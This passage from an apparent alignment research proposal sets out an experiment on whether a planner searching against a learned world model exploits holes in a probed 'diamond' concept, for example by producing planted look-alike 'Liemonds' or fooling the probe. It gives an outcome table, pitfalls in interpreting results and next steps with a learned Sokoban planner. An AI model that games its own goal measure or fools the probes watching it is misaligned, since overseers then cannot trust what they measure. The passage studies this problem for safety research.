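|---|---|---|
| All three measures rise, and the model correctly predicts light Liemonds | The concept rejects a look-alike it never met | Strong support for the grounding argument |
| Predicted score rises, realised score and true outcome fall | The world model is wrong about unfamiliar plans | Supports the opponents, unless feedback repairs it |
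| The same, but feedback removes the fall and ordinary extra training doesn't | The planner's mistakes corrected the model | Supports the grounding argument, at the cost of some failed plans |
| Predicted and realised scores rise, true outcome falls, only with equal-weight Liemonds | Training never needed the distinction | Both sides should expect this |
| The same with light Liemonds, and the model predicts sparks | The concept is wrong although the recordings gave it reason to be right | Strong support for the opponents |
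| The same, but the model predicts no sparks | The planner fooled the probe | Counts against the method of finding the concept |
| Feedback removes the fall only after someone refits the probe | Prediction taught the model the difference, but the goal did not follow | Each side is partly right |
| Success falls with the cross-entropy planner but not with the fixed candidates | The search reaches holes that ordinary plans don't | Fits Turner's argument about grader optimization |

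A planted Liemond makes the experiment easy to interpret, but because the engineer put that possible hole there on purpose, the result doesn't show how often holes occur naturally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that with a large enough set of policies, a world model will almost inevitably rank some pair of them in the wrong order. A planner won't necessarily reach that pair, however. To estimate roughly how many natural holes the search reaches, the engineer could run it again without any planted look-alike and examine every high-scoring plan with a poor true outcome.

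### Results that could mislead

- *The search is too weak to find a hole.* Nothing happens because the planner never considers a Liemond plan. The engineer can count such plans among the candidates. Three per 10,000 gives about a 95% chance that a full set contains at least one.
- *The world model can't imagine the Liemond.* It predicts a blur or a coloured stone, so the plan scores badly and the concept looks safe. A hand-written Liemond plan will show this, as will a fall that appears only with the perfect simulator.
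- *The search misses the good plans.* Low success looks like exploitation. Jia and colleagues check for this by scoring a known solution. On 64 Push-T tasks, the standard planner failed 20 times, and in 17 of these DINO-WM scored the known solution above every candidate they had recorded, so the search was at fault. On Metaworld, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures went the other way. Quadrupling the candidates per round raised success on Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96 new tasks, and left it about the same on Metaworld (45 and 43 of 112).
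- *No plan can reach the goal in time.* If digging three diamonds takes longer than a plan lasts, the score can't favour success. Jia and colleagues had to shorten their Metaworld tasks for this reason.
- *The score runs out of range.* If five diamonds and 20 Liemonds both get the maximum score, the tie-breaking rule decides. The engineer should break ties at random and report how many there were.
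- *Replanning hides the mistake.* The main measurements should use one plan carried out to the end, with replanning tested separately.

### Moving to a learned planner

If the hand-written version gives clear results, the next step is to test a network that learned to plan. The Sokoban network is an obvious candidate. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes its public release as a model for research on inner alignment, but also warns that the network may not behave like a utility maximiser. Taufeeque and colleagues found "sort of a value function" in the network, but there is no obvious place in it to insert a different goal.

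A better subject would be a similar network trained in the workshop on many goals, such as bricks, red stones or a clean floor, each supplied as a short list of numbers. The engineer would leave diamonds out of the training goals, find the network's representation of them, and insert it where the goals normally go. The brick control would then use a goal the planner had learned.

The number of plans is harder to control in such a network. The engineer could give it more computing steps before it acts, as in the Sokoban experiments, but would have to show with bricks that the extra steps improve its plans. A learned planner may also have no predicted score that the engineer can read. Without one, the engineer can tell from the experiment that more thinking produces more Liemonds, but not whether the cause is a wrong prediction or a wrong concept.
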